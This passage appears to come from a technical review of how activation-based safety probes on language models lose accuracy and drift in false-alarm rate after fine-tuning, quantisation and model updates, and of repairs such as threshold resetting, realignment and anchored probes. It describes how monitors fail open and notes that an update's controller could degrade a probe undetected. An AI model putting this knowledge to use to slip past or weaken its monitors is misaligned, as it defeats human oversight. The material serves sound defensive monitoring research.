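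A probe counted as "repaired" if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or ended up above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would meet the first condition by returning to 0.85, which is still a large drop by the benchmark's definition, and would meet the second without any repair. The count of 111 out of 111 therefore doesn't show that realignment restored the probes to their original accuracy.

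The AUROC figures are better evidence that realignment restored the probes. The personal-information probes needed repair in 51 of 54 cells, and realignment returned their AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are typical results for the best version of the map, so individual probes may have recovered less, but on average they recovered almost fully.

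Dingeto got the same result in small models, where a map fitted without labels restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions. These directions are a small part of the space, which suggests a host may not need a huge number of prompts to fit the map.

The repair still has to be done separately for each tuned model and each layer that a probe reads. The host needs to run the prompts through the tuned model and should keep some labelled prompts to check the repair. Even if the AUROC is good, the old alarm threshold may still be wrong. Bakker and Louizos try to avoid repair by training probes on the distances between an activation and the activations for a fixed set of examples.

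### From two small models to a customer's fine-tuning job

Duan's two models have 2 billion and 7 billion weights, far fewer than the models most hosts would guard with probes. Two models are too few to show whether larger ones drift less. Bakker and Louizos found smaller losses in the larger of their two Qwen models, but two models from one family can't establish a trend either. The high-stakes probe adds little evidence, since its prompts come from templates and Duan treats it as a diagnostic. Leaving it out makes the results slightly worse, with large drops in 48% of LoRA cells and 59% of QLoRA cells.

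The choice of fine-tuning jobs matters more. Of the four adapters for each model, two are trained for safety and one to remove personal information. A typical customer wants a model that writes in the company's style or handles its support requests. Only the general-instruction adapter comes close to that kind of fine-tuning, and Duan doesn't report its results separately.

Some evidence suggests that safety training damages probes more than other fine-tuning does. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, after equal amounts of training, adapters trained on safety data damaged a frozen probe more than one trained on Alpaca's general instructions. One of its two safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the comparison holds for the other. The study measured errors at a threshold, so it doesn't show whether the ranking suffered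 in the same way. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that safety training was the only task it tested that disrupted features mainly in earlier layers. An early change passes through every later layer, so it could affect probes at more depths. If safety training is unusually damaging, Duan's average rates are too pessimistic for ordinary customers.

General tuning can also cause large drops, though, as Duan's totals for personal information show. At least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning cells for this property had large drops. Of the 420 cells, 300 come from the safety and privacy adapters, including the merged ones, and 120 from the general-instruction adapter. Even if all 300 safety and privacy cells had large drops, at least 44 of the 120 general-instruction cells (37%) must have had them too. The totals for the other three properties are too low to give a minimum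 in the same way.

Duan also hasn't shown that the repair works for such jobs. Duan describes the three updates in the repair test as a privacy adapter and "safety-style updates", which apparently leaves out the general-instruction adapter. The repair may well work there too, because realignment uses no information about an adapter's purpose.

Ordinary tuning can disturb a safety probe, possibly because safety shares parts of the model with other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tuned five Llama and Qwen models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then measured how much the main directions of weight change overlapped. Maths tuning and harmful tuning overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversal of the model's original safety training. In models with extra safety tuning, the greatest overlap was between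 the maths and safety changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* similarly reports that features for computer code changed even under tuning unrelated to programming.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that activations for harmful prompts and maths prompts occupy overlapping regions, and concluded that safety isn't linearly separable in language models. This conclusion is too strong if it means that linear probes can't detect harmful prompts, because many do so with an AUROC above 0.9. Two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a boundary, as two parallel lines do, and the overlap measure doesn't detect this separation. The study suggests a plausible cause of Duan's results but doesn't test it, because it didn't run any frozen probes.

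## Alarm rates at a fixed threshold after a model update

A model update can leave a probe's AUROC almost unchanged and still make its alarm rate far too high or too low. The probe may rank prompts as well as before, but the host chose the threshold for the old scores. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Suppose the scores of harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The table shows what happens if an update shifts every score by the same amount.

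| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +0.8 | 6.3% | 93% | 0.983 |
| −0.8 | 0.1% | 45% | 0.983 |

A probe fails closed if, at a fixed threshold, it flags at least twice as many benign prompts after a model update as before, and fails open if it flags at most half as many. When a probe fails closed, users get refusals for ordinary requests, or the second classifier in a cascade has to process more prompts. Failing open is worse for safety and harder to notice, because nobody complains when a prompt isn't flagged.

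A new threshold would fix both cases in the table, but only because every score moved by the same amount. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated this kind of shift and compared it with a weakening of the signal relative to noise. The shift left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, not far above guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. A weaker signal makes harmful and benign scores overlap more, which moving the threshold cannot change. Varshney constructed these scores, so the simulation can't measure how often these failures occur in practice.

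### Sixteen public updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how often a fixed threshold fails after a model update. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to a later version of the model. They tested 16 updates to open-weight models of up to 9 billion weights and repeated the test on a second dataset for two of the updates, for a total of 18 tests.

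Each probe averages the activations over a prompt's tokens at one layer, chosen for the best AUROC on the original model. The researchers set the threshold on 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts and measured the false-positive rate on others. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so it can vary with the sample. They therefore split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times and averaged the results.

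The study has two phases, which differ in so many ways that adding their counts together would be misleading:

- **Base-model phase.** Every update starts from a base model, which has learnt only to continue text. Six of the seven updates turn it into the developer's chat model, and the other replaces the base version of Llama-3-8B with that of Llama-3.1-8B. All the models read prompts as plain text. The researchers did not choose these updates by a written rule.
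- **Chat-model phase.** Four of the nine updates replace a chat model with a newer release, and five are successive steps in training a chat model. The chat models read prompts in their usual chat format. The researchers fixed the rule for choosing these updates before they had any test scores.

The threshold failed closed in eight of nine tests in the base-model phase. In the chat-model phase, it failed closed in two of nine tests and failed open in one. The table gives ten of the 18 results.

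| Update | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base-model phase** | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to chat model | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.004 |
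| **Chat-model phase** | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B, first step of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.004 |

The largest rise in false alarms came when Mistral-7B was turned into a chat model, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the separate random splits. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in either phase. None of the 18 probes would count as stale under the AUROC limits in Duan's benchmark.

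In every test that failed closed, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, as it would if all scores had gone up. The Mistral chat update from v0.1 to v0.2 instead halved the share of harmful prompts caught. This is the most worrying result in the study, but only a single case. The release also changed how the model encodes token positions, and Shire and Kim can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights.

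### How firm the counts are

Three of the eight failures in the base-model phase, and one of the two that failed closed in the chat-model phase, are borderline, with ratios between 2.0 and 2.4 and ranges over random splits that include 2. Even on the original model, the choice of prompts alone causes some error in meeting the 1% target. Among the seven base-model updates on the main dataset, the threshold missed that target by clearly more than it had on the original model only for Mistral and Gemma. At a 5% target, where the choice of prompts matters less, it did so for all but Qwen.

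The number of failures also depends on the target false-positive rate. In the example at the start, a shift of +0.8 raises a 1% rate about sixfold but a 5% rate only fourfold, to about 20%. The real updates followed this pattern. With a 5% target, four of the nine tests in the base-model phase failed closed. In the chat-model phase, one failed closed and one failed open. A host that uses a probe to screen traffic for a second classifier may well choose a target near 5%, where a smaller proportional increase can still produce many more extra alarms than at 1%.

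The choice of tokens matters even more. For the chat-model phase, Shire and Kim trained another set of probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt. With these probes, three updates failed open and none failed closed. One of the three, from Llama-3 chat to Llama-3.1 chat, had failed closed when the probe averaged over tokens. They also reselected the layer and training settings, so the choice of tokens may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a host can't assume from the table that its own probe would fail in the same direction.

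The difference between the phases has no clear explanation either. It could come from the kind of update, the prompt format or the dataset. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission from October 2026, *The Base Case*, which found that updates to a chat model moved a threshold less than updates to a base model. That would make the kind of update a likely cause. It is also moderately good news for fine-tuning services, whose customers mostly start from chat models.

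Other explanations look less likely. Running identical weights on a different graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by no more than 0.3% of its value. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference, since seven of the nine tests in the base-model phase still failed closed.

### Benign prompts that look harmful

An update can raise a probe's false-positive rate on harmless prompts that use alarming words without changing it on ordinary prompts. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised false alarms on the main test set by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the safe prompts in XSTest as before. After Mistral-7B became a chat model, a probe at its middle layer flagged 48% of these safe prompts, up from 5.3%. A host that tests its threshold only on ordinary prompts could miss this increase.

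Similarly, Tsatsos found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the share of harmful-sounding benign prompts flagged by the probes rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the distilled reasoning models, although AUROC on that test set changed by at most 0.042. The study used the default threshold for logistic regression, a predicted probability of 0.5, rather than one chosen for a particular false-positive rate.

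Small changes in the rate per prompt can also add up when a model works as an agent, because a monitor checks many steps in each task. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), Gao points out that the false-positive rate per step doesn't determine how many tasks have at least one false alarm. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger one. Doubling the rate to 2% raises that to about 64%. Real steps aren't independent, so a host would have to measure the rate over whole tasks.

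### The mean and the spread of benign scores

Shire and Kim found that two numbers account for most of the change in false alarms: the mean of the benign scores and their standard deviation. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for these before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for them afterwards. The model takes each benign prompt's old score s and replaces it with

s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀.

This shifts and rescales the distribution but keeps its shape. The false-positive rate that the model gives is the share of the new scores above the old threshold.

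The spread of benign scores matters because a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate is far out in the tail. In the opening example, suppose an update lowers the mean from 0 to −0.3 but widens the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. The threshold is then (2.33 + 0.3)/1.3 = 2.02 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2.2% even though the average benign prompt scores lower.

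The researchers registered their predictions for the chat-model phase before they had any test scores. They tested each of the nine updates at seven layers. In 90.5% of these 63 cases, the full model's prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in the false-positive rate. A simpler version that shifts the scores without stretching them was this close in 73.0%. Many of the cases were easy to predict because the false-positive rate hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it did change, the full model was this close in 17 and the simpler version in 9.

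The statistical model needs the mean and standard deviation of the scores after the update, so it can explain a change that has already happened but can't forecast one. It does suggest that these updates mostly shifted and stretched the scores and kept the prompts in roughly the same order. Retraining also supports this, since a new probe trained on the updated language model typically had an AUROC within 0.01 of the frozen probe's.

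### A check that needs no labels

A host can turn this into a test by keeping the benign prompts it used to set the threshold. After an update, it runs them through the new model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If it treats the scores as normally distributed, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with the wider spread, G is 2.2% divided by 1%, or about 2.2, so the host would get a warning.

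Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the base-model phase. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, with the probe failing closed or open. They ran the check on different prompts from those they used to decide whether a combination was damaged. The table compares the check with three alternatives.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
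|---|---|---|
| AUROC limits based on Duan's | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

A host that monitored only AUROC would have missed nearly all of the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions, raises a warning for almost half of the harmless updates. Comparing activations doesn't help much either. On a standard similarity measure where 1 means a match, the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet false alarms more than tripled.

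Counting the stored prompts above the threshold works about as well as the formula and is easier to explain, but the formula has an advantage when the host has few prompts. With 200 prompts, a 1% rate corresponds to two prompts, so the count depends mostly on chance, while the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200 scores. In the researchers' tests with 200 prompts, the formula was better than the count at ranking damaged cases above undamaged ones.

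The check is less reliable for small changes. The Qwen update damaged about three layers on average, and the check flagged one of them. The check also scores no harmful prompts, so it gives no direct evidence of how the probe handles them. Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update can deliberately degrade a probe without setting off the AUROC or label-free checks, so a host also needs its own labelled harmful test prompts and a reference set that outsiders can't alter.

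### General and safety-related tuning data

The updates described so far are releases by model developers, which usually involve much more training than a customer's fine-tuning job. To get closer to hosted fine-tuning, Shire and Kim trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the base version of Mistral-7B. They trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless, with runs of 25, 100 or 400 steps on each.

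The average error is the mean, over the layers, of the absolute value of ln(false-positive rate / 1%). An average error of 0 means the rate is on target at every layer, and 0.69 means it is typically twice or half the target. The table converts the average errors back into factors.

| Training steps | Alpaca: typical factor off target | PKU-SafeRLHF: typical factor off target | Ratio of the logarithmic errors |
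|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 4.9 to 7.8 | 5.5 |

The ratios in the last column compare errors on the logarithmic scale, so a ratio of 5.5 doesn't mean 5.5 times as many false alarms. The difference between PKU-SafeRLHF and Alpaca is large by either measure. HH-harmless gave similar ratios, from 5.4 to 7.0. Its conversations contained some of the test prompts, but removing them didn't change the conclusion. The comparison between PKU-SafeRLHF and Alpaca is cleaner because the researchers found no exact copies of test prompts in either dataset's training data.

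These ratios have wide ranges, roughly 2 to 10, which reflect only the choice of test prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranges don't show how much repeated runs would vary. But the safety data did more damage at all three lengths of training, as the researchers had predicted.

With all three datasets, the error was largest after just 25 steps, though they had also predicted that more training would do more damage. If every step used the same number of examples, those runs had seen only about 400 examples by then. A host therefore can't assume that small fine-tuning jobs change a model too little to need checks.

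The datasets may differ because they moved the activations by different amounts along the probe's direction. After 25 steps, PKU-SafeRLHF had moved the average benign activation at layer 12 by a distance of 51, and Alpaca had moved it by 29, in units based on the original standard deviations. Both shifts were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of 0.041 and −0.001. Multiplying each distance by its cosine gives the shift along that direction, which was about 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.04 for Alpaca, so Alpaca's shift hardly affected the score.

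Shire and Kim think that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. This is plausible, since the training may teach the model to treat more prompts with caution, but they present it as an interpretation and didn't test it.

The Alpaca result is encouraging for a typical customer. On average, fewer than 2 of the 51 combinations of run and layer were damaged, although the label-free check missed most of those. But Alpaca is only one dataset, and Mistral-7B v0.1 is a base model, while customers usually start from a chat model. Some ordinary customers also train refusals. For example, a company might teach its support assistant to turn down questions about anything except its products. The study doesn't show whether the effect of such training on a probe would be closer to that of Alpaca or that of safety data.

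### Re-setting the threshold and other repairs

Resetting the threshold was the most dependable repair in the study. The host runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine tests of the base-model phase, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Fresh benign prompts worked about as well.

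Resetting the threshold after an update doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update, the probe with its old threshold caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, but only because it also flagged 15% of benign ones. With a new threshold it caught 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. On the second dataset, the rate fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% with a new threshold. In the other seven tests, the rate with a new threshold stayed close to the old rate or rose. The results with new thresholds come from the base-model phase, so they don't cover the Mistral chat update that failed open.

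Duan's measurements suggest that the loss can be larger. Duan measured the share of harmful prompts each probe could catch with a threshold chosen on the updated model for a 1% false-positive rate, which is equivalent to re-setting the threshold perfectly. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss across all updates was 10 percentage points. The test sets were small, but a loss this large is a good reason to also test a re-set probe on labelled harmful prompts.

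The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold restored the target rate only when the benign prompts came from the population on which the original threshold had been validated. This is a problem for a fine-tuning service, because a threshold that flags 1% of general questions may flag far more of the prompts sent to a customer's medical or security model.

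The accuracy of the new threshold also depends on the number of prompts used to set it. Even with 1,000 representative prompts, the true false-positive rate will typically be about 0.3 percentage points above or below the 1% target. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao concluded that 23 independent harmless examples were too few to set a threshold even for a 10% rate.

A host could instead set the threshold using live traffic, which it has plenty of. One method is to keep the share of prompts flagged constant, which works while the share of harmful prompts stays the same. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful and the old threshold flags 14 prompts, 4 of them harmful. After the update, the host chooses the threshold that again flags the 14 highest-scoring prompts. If 50 of every 1,000 prompts are now harmful, those 14 can include at most 28% of the harmful ones.

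When harmful traffic rose from 1% to 5% in the study, the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on the main dataset. At 25% harmful traffic, it caught at most 5%. The method therefore works worst during a surge of misuse, when the host most needs the probe.

Another repair based on traffic did worse than doing nothing in eight of nine tests. The probes standardise each number in an activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and this repair recomputes both values from new prompts. The original values came from training data that was half harmful. Suppose a number averages 0 for benign prompts and 2 for harmful ones. In the training data its mean is 1, so a typical benign prompt is 1 below average. In traffic that is 1% harmful the mean is 0.02, so the same prompt is almost average and the probe scores it as more harmful. With traffic like this, false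 positives came to between 5 and 24 times their target. Recomputing the values from the balanced training prompts instead brought false positives to between 1.0 and 1.7 times the target, but the host needs to have kept those prompts and their labels.

Realignment worked well by AUROC in Duan's tests but was much less dependable for false alarms. Shire and Kim tried it on both phases and on the nine LoRA runs. With a map fitted by a form of least squares, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A map that could only rotate and shift the activations did better, but was still that far off in six of nine cases in the base-model phase, four of nine in the chat-model phase and three of the nine LoRA runs. A small mismatch in the mean or spread of the scores hardly affects AUROC but has a large effect in the tail. A host that realigns a probe should therefore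 measure its false-positive rate afterwards and, if necessary, reset the threshold using the realigned scores.

### The unexplained difference from Duan's results

The two studies differ on how much fine-tuning damages the ranking itself. The median drop in AUROC after LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's benchmark, but about 0.009 at the selected layer in Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs. The worst average drop was 0.047, in a run whose training data contained test prompts. Bakker and Louizos's results are closer to Duan's.

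The studies use different models, training data and test prompts. Duan's probes read the last token at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim's average over tokens and use the layer that worked best on the original model. Shire and Kim's own results suggest these choices might matter. At other layers in the base-model phase, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106, and the probes that read only the last token had one drop of 0.048. But no experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Shire and Kim call the difference unexplained. Until someone runs that experiment, a host can't rely on the smaller drops to skip checking AUROC, or on a stable AUROC to conclude that its alarm rate is unchanged.

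## Probes built or retrained to survive fine-tuning

A provider can repair a probe damaged by an update by realigning it and setting a new threshold, but could also try to build a probe that fine-tuning damages less. In the best published result, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, and their "anchored" probes lost less than half as much AUROC as ordinary ones. Other researchers train the probe on the base model, before any chat training, or keep refitting it while the model trains. Providers would still have to check alarm rates on each tuned model with any of these designs, because the experiments mostly measure how well probes rank examples.

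### Describing a prompt by its distances to fixed examples

An ordinary probe reads the coordinates of an activation, which change if fine-tuning rotates the space. An anchored probe reads how far the activation lies from the activations of a few hundred fixed prompts, the anchors. Bakker and Louizos use the angle between two vectors as the distance:

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| · |v|) )

With k anchors a_1 to a_k, the k numbers s(h(x), h(a_1)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k)) represent a prompt x. Logistic regression then fits a linear probe to these numbers, using labeled training prompts. The anchors don't need labels.

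Suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers with length 1. Anchor A points at 0° and anchor B at 90°. A harmful prompt lies at 20° and a benign one at 70°. The ordinary probe's score is the first number, and the anchored probe's score is the distance to B minus the distance to A. Fine-tuning then rotates every activation clockwise by 90°, which puts the harmful prompt at −70° and the benign one at −20°.

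| Probe score | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, before tuning | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary probe, after tuning | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Anchored probe, before tuning | 50 | −50 |
| Anchored probe, after tuning, with anchors run through the tuned model | 50 | −50 |
| Anchored probe, after tuning, with stored anchor activations | 90 | 90 |

The rotation reverses the ordinary probe's ranking. It doesn't affect the anchored probe if the host also runs the anchors through the tuned model, because the prompt and anchor activations rotate by the same amount. If the host keeps the anchor activations from the original model, only the prompt activations rotate, and in this example the anchored probe can no longer distinguish between the prompts.

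Even with fresh anchor activations, this argument holds only for rotations and changes in length. Angles between activations can change if fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart, but adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 37° apart. Real updates probably include shifts like this, since Shire and Kim found that updates moved the average score of benign prompts.

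### Anchored probes after quantisation and fine-tuning

Bakker and Louizos tested two versions of the anchored probe. The local version measures distances at one layer, and the global version joins the activations from several layers into a single vector and measures distances between these vectors. For the tests on updated models, they used the same six layers as Duan. They trained the probes on 315 XSTest prompts, which also served as the anchors, and tested them on the other 135.

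The fine-tuning data shared no prompts with XSTest. Half the examples kept their original harmless answers, and the other half paired an unsafe request with a short refusal. The table gives the change in AUROC, averaged over three splits of the XSTest prompts and, for fine-tuning, over three training runs. The figures for ordinary and local anchored probes are also averaged over the six layers. All anchored probes here use stored anchor activations from the original model.

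| Model and update | Ordinary | Local anchored | Global anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | |
| NF4 quantisation | −0.036 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| INT8 quantisation | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.074 | −0.042 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.071 | −0.033 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.068 | −0.033 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.036 |
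| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| NF4 quantisation | −0.002 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| INT8 quantisation | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.048 | −0.067 | −0.001 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.058 | −0.075 | −0.012 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.081 | −0.130 | −0.003 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.051 | −0.065 | −0.004 |

The global probes lost less than half as much AUROC as the ordinary ones in all eight fine-tuning comparisons, and almost none on the larger model. They also started from a high AUROC, 0.993 on the smaller model and 0.995 on the larger. Local anchoring reduced the loss on the smaller model but increased it on the larger one after every kind of fine-tuning. In the worst case, the local probes lost 0.130, compared with 0.081 for the ordinary probes.

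### Why the global version does better

The rotation argument can't explain why the global probes succeeded. It applies only if the host runs the anchors through the tuned model, and these probes used stored activations. Bakker and Louizos repeated the fine-tuning tests with fresh anchor activations. Averaging their results over the four fine-tuning updates gives the following changes in AUROC.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
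|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.092 | −0.060 |
| Local anchored, stored anchors | −0.063 | −0.084 |
| Local anchored, fresh anchors | −0.053 | −0.045 |
| Global anchored, stored anchors | −0.036 | −0.005 |
| Global anchored, fresh anchors | −0.047 | −0.008 |

With fresh anchors, the local probes lost less than the ordinary ones on both models, and this held for each of the eight updates. This somewhat supports the rotation argument, and the comparison is fair because both kinds of probe read one layer at a time. But the gain was modest on the larger model, and fresh anchors made the global probes slightly worse on average. Bakker and Louizos conclude that the cancelling of movements isn't what makes the global version robust.

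Much of its robustness may come simply from reading six layers together. Suppose the activations at all six layers have equal length and a prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to an anchor at each layer. If an update lowers the similarity to 0.3 at one layer, a local probe there receives a very different number, but the similarity between the joined vectors falls only to (5 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.8. The quantisation results fit this explanation, since the ordinary probes' losses on the 3-billion-weight model came mainly from one layer and the global probes were barely affected.

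An ordinary probe could also read the six joined layers, as Anthropic's production-style probes do with all layers. Bakker and Louizos didn't test such a probe after these updates, so nobody knows how much of the gain requires anchors. A provider that already has a probe on several layers should probably run this comparison before switching.

The results also depend on whether the distance measure uses the angle or its cosine. When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine, the global probes on the smaller model lost 0.063 to 0.077 after fine-tuning, about twice as much as with the angle. With the cosine and fresh anchors, the losses after training on 512 examples were 0.107 and 0.126, worse than for ordinary probes. The cosine and the angle contain the same information, so a method that is robust with the angle but much less so with the cosine may not be reliable on new tasks.

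These tests cover only unsafe requests in XSTest, the property on which Duan's probes held up best. All the fine-tuning jobs taught refusals, and AUROC is the only metric reported for the update tests. It is still unknown whether anchoring keeps the false-positive rate near its target, or whether it helps with personal information, the property on which Duan's probes did worst.

### Moving an anchored probe to a different model

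Anchoring also lets a provider use the same probe on an unrelated model, which isn't possible with an ordinary probe. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance in two of their main tasks, even though the models have the same number of layers and the same activation size. An anchored probe can move even between models of different sizes, because it always receives one number per anchor. For an unrelated model, the provider has to run the anchors through that model, since anchor activations stored from the old model can't be compared with the new model's activations.

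For their main safety test, Bakker and Louizos took six models' answers to prompts from two public datasets and had Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate classifier, label each answer as safe or unsafe. They then trained anchored probes to predict these labels. The transferred figures below are for the probe that worked best on other models in the original group, chosen without any labels from the new model.

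| Model that the probe reads | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another of the six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails results for the last three models are imprecise because only 1% to 5% of their answers were unsafe. Even so, the drop on Gemma and GPT-OSS is too large for the probe to serve as a safeguard. Bakker and Louizos also found that the share of unsafe answers caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did. So a provider would do better to collect labels and train a new probe for a new model family.

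The stored-anchor version needs labelled prompts once, for the original model, and no extra run for each customer's fine-tuned copy. With fresh anchors, the provider would run a few hundred unlabelled prompts through every tuned model and store the results. For an 8-billion-weight Llama with all 32 layers and 600 anchors, the results take up about 315 megabytes per customer in 32-bit numbers, more than many LoRA adapters. Computing the distances also takes about 157 million operations for each token scored, or about 1% of what the model itself uses. This would add little computation for a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt, but a probe that scores every token would lose some of its computational advantage.

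### Training the probe on the base model

A provider would normally train its probe on the chat model it serves, but a probe trained on the base model might survive fine-tuning better. It can't rely on directions that refusal training adds later, and customers' fine-tuning may disturb those directions most. This explanation is speculative, but *Feature Drift* gives it some support by finding that base-model features remain relevant in chat models, although the way they activate shifts. A base-trained probe could therefore still rank inputs in the same order but need a new threshold.

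*The Base Case*, the October 2026 submission on fixed thresholds, tests the idea directly. According to its subtitle, safety probes trained on the base model best withstand post-training (the developer's training after the base model) and fine-tuning. The paper is under review at ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for language research. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the researchers trained probes on the base model and later checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, then ran each probe unchanged on the other checkpoints and on fine-tuned copies of the final one. The rankings survived, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate drifted. The summary gives no AUROC figures, so it doesn't show how large the base model's advantage is.

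The result can be reconciled with Shire and Kim's own finding that thresholds failed more often after updates from a base model, because a provider can take the probe's direction and threshold from different checkpoints. It could train the direction w on the base model, then choose the threshold T by scoring benign prompts through the released chat model. The direction would already have survived the developer's training of the chat model, and because customers fine-tune that model, the threshold would have to survive only their fine-tuning.

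Shire and Kim also summarise *Fighting the Drift*, another October 2026 submission, which follows frozen probes on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B through the stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. At each stage, the researchers compared the frozen probe with a new one, using AUROC and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the gap between the two probes appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which is the kind of training customers usually buy, although a developer's supervised stage is much longer than a typical customer's job.

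*Fighting the Drift* reports weaker results for realignment than Duan's benchmark did. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap, but it sometimes did worse than the new probe and sometimes worse than even the frozen one. A provider that relies on realignment should therefore keep labelled prompts to test the result.

Tsatsos, who compared distilled and chat models, also trained probes on base models. The probes kept most of their AUROC but flagged more harmless prompts on the distilled models. Shire and Kim describe larger problems in work by Das and Fioretto, whose probes lost accuracy at most layers when moved from Qwen2.5-7B's base version to its chat version. Das and Fioretto therefore advise retraining probes after fine-tuning. On the same pair, Shire and Kim found more false alarms but no loss of AUROC, so the lower accuracy may come from shifted scores rather than a worse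 ranking. Shire and Kim's figures are also for the best layer, while Das and Fioretto looked at many layers.

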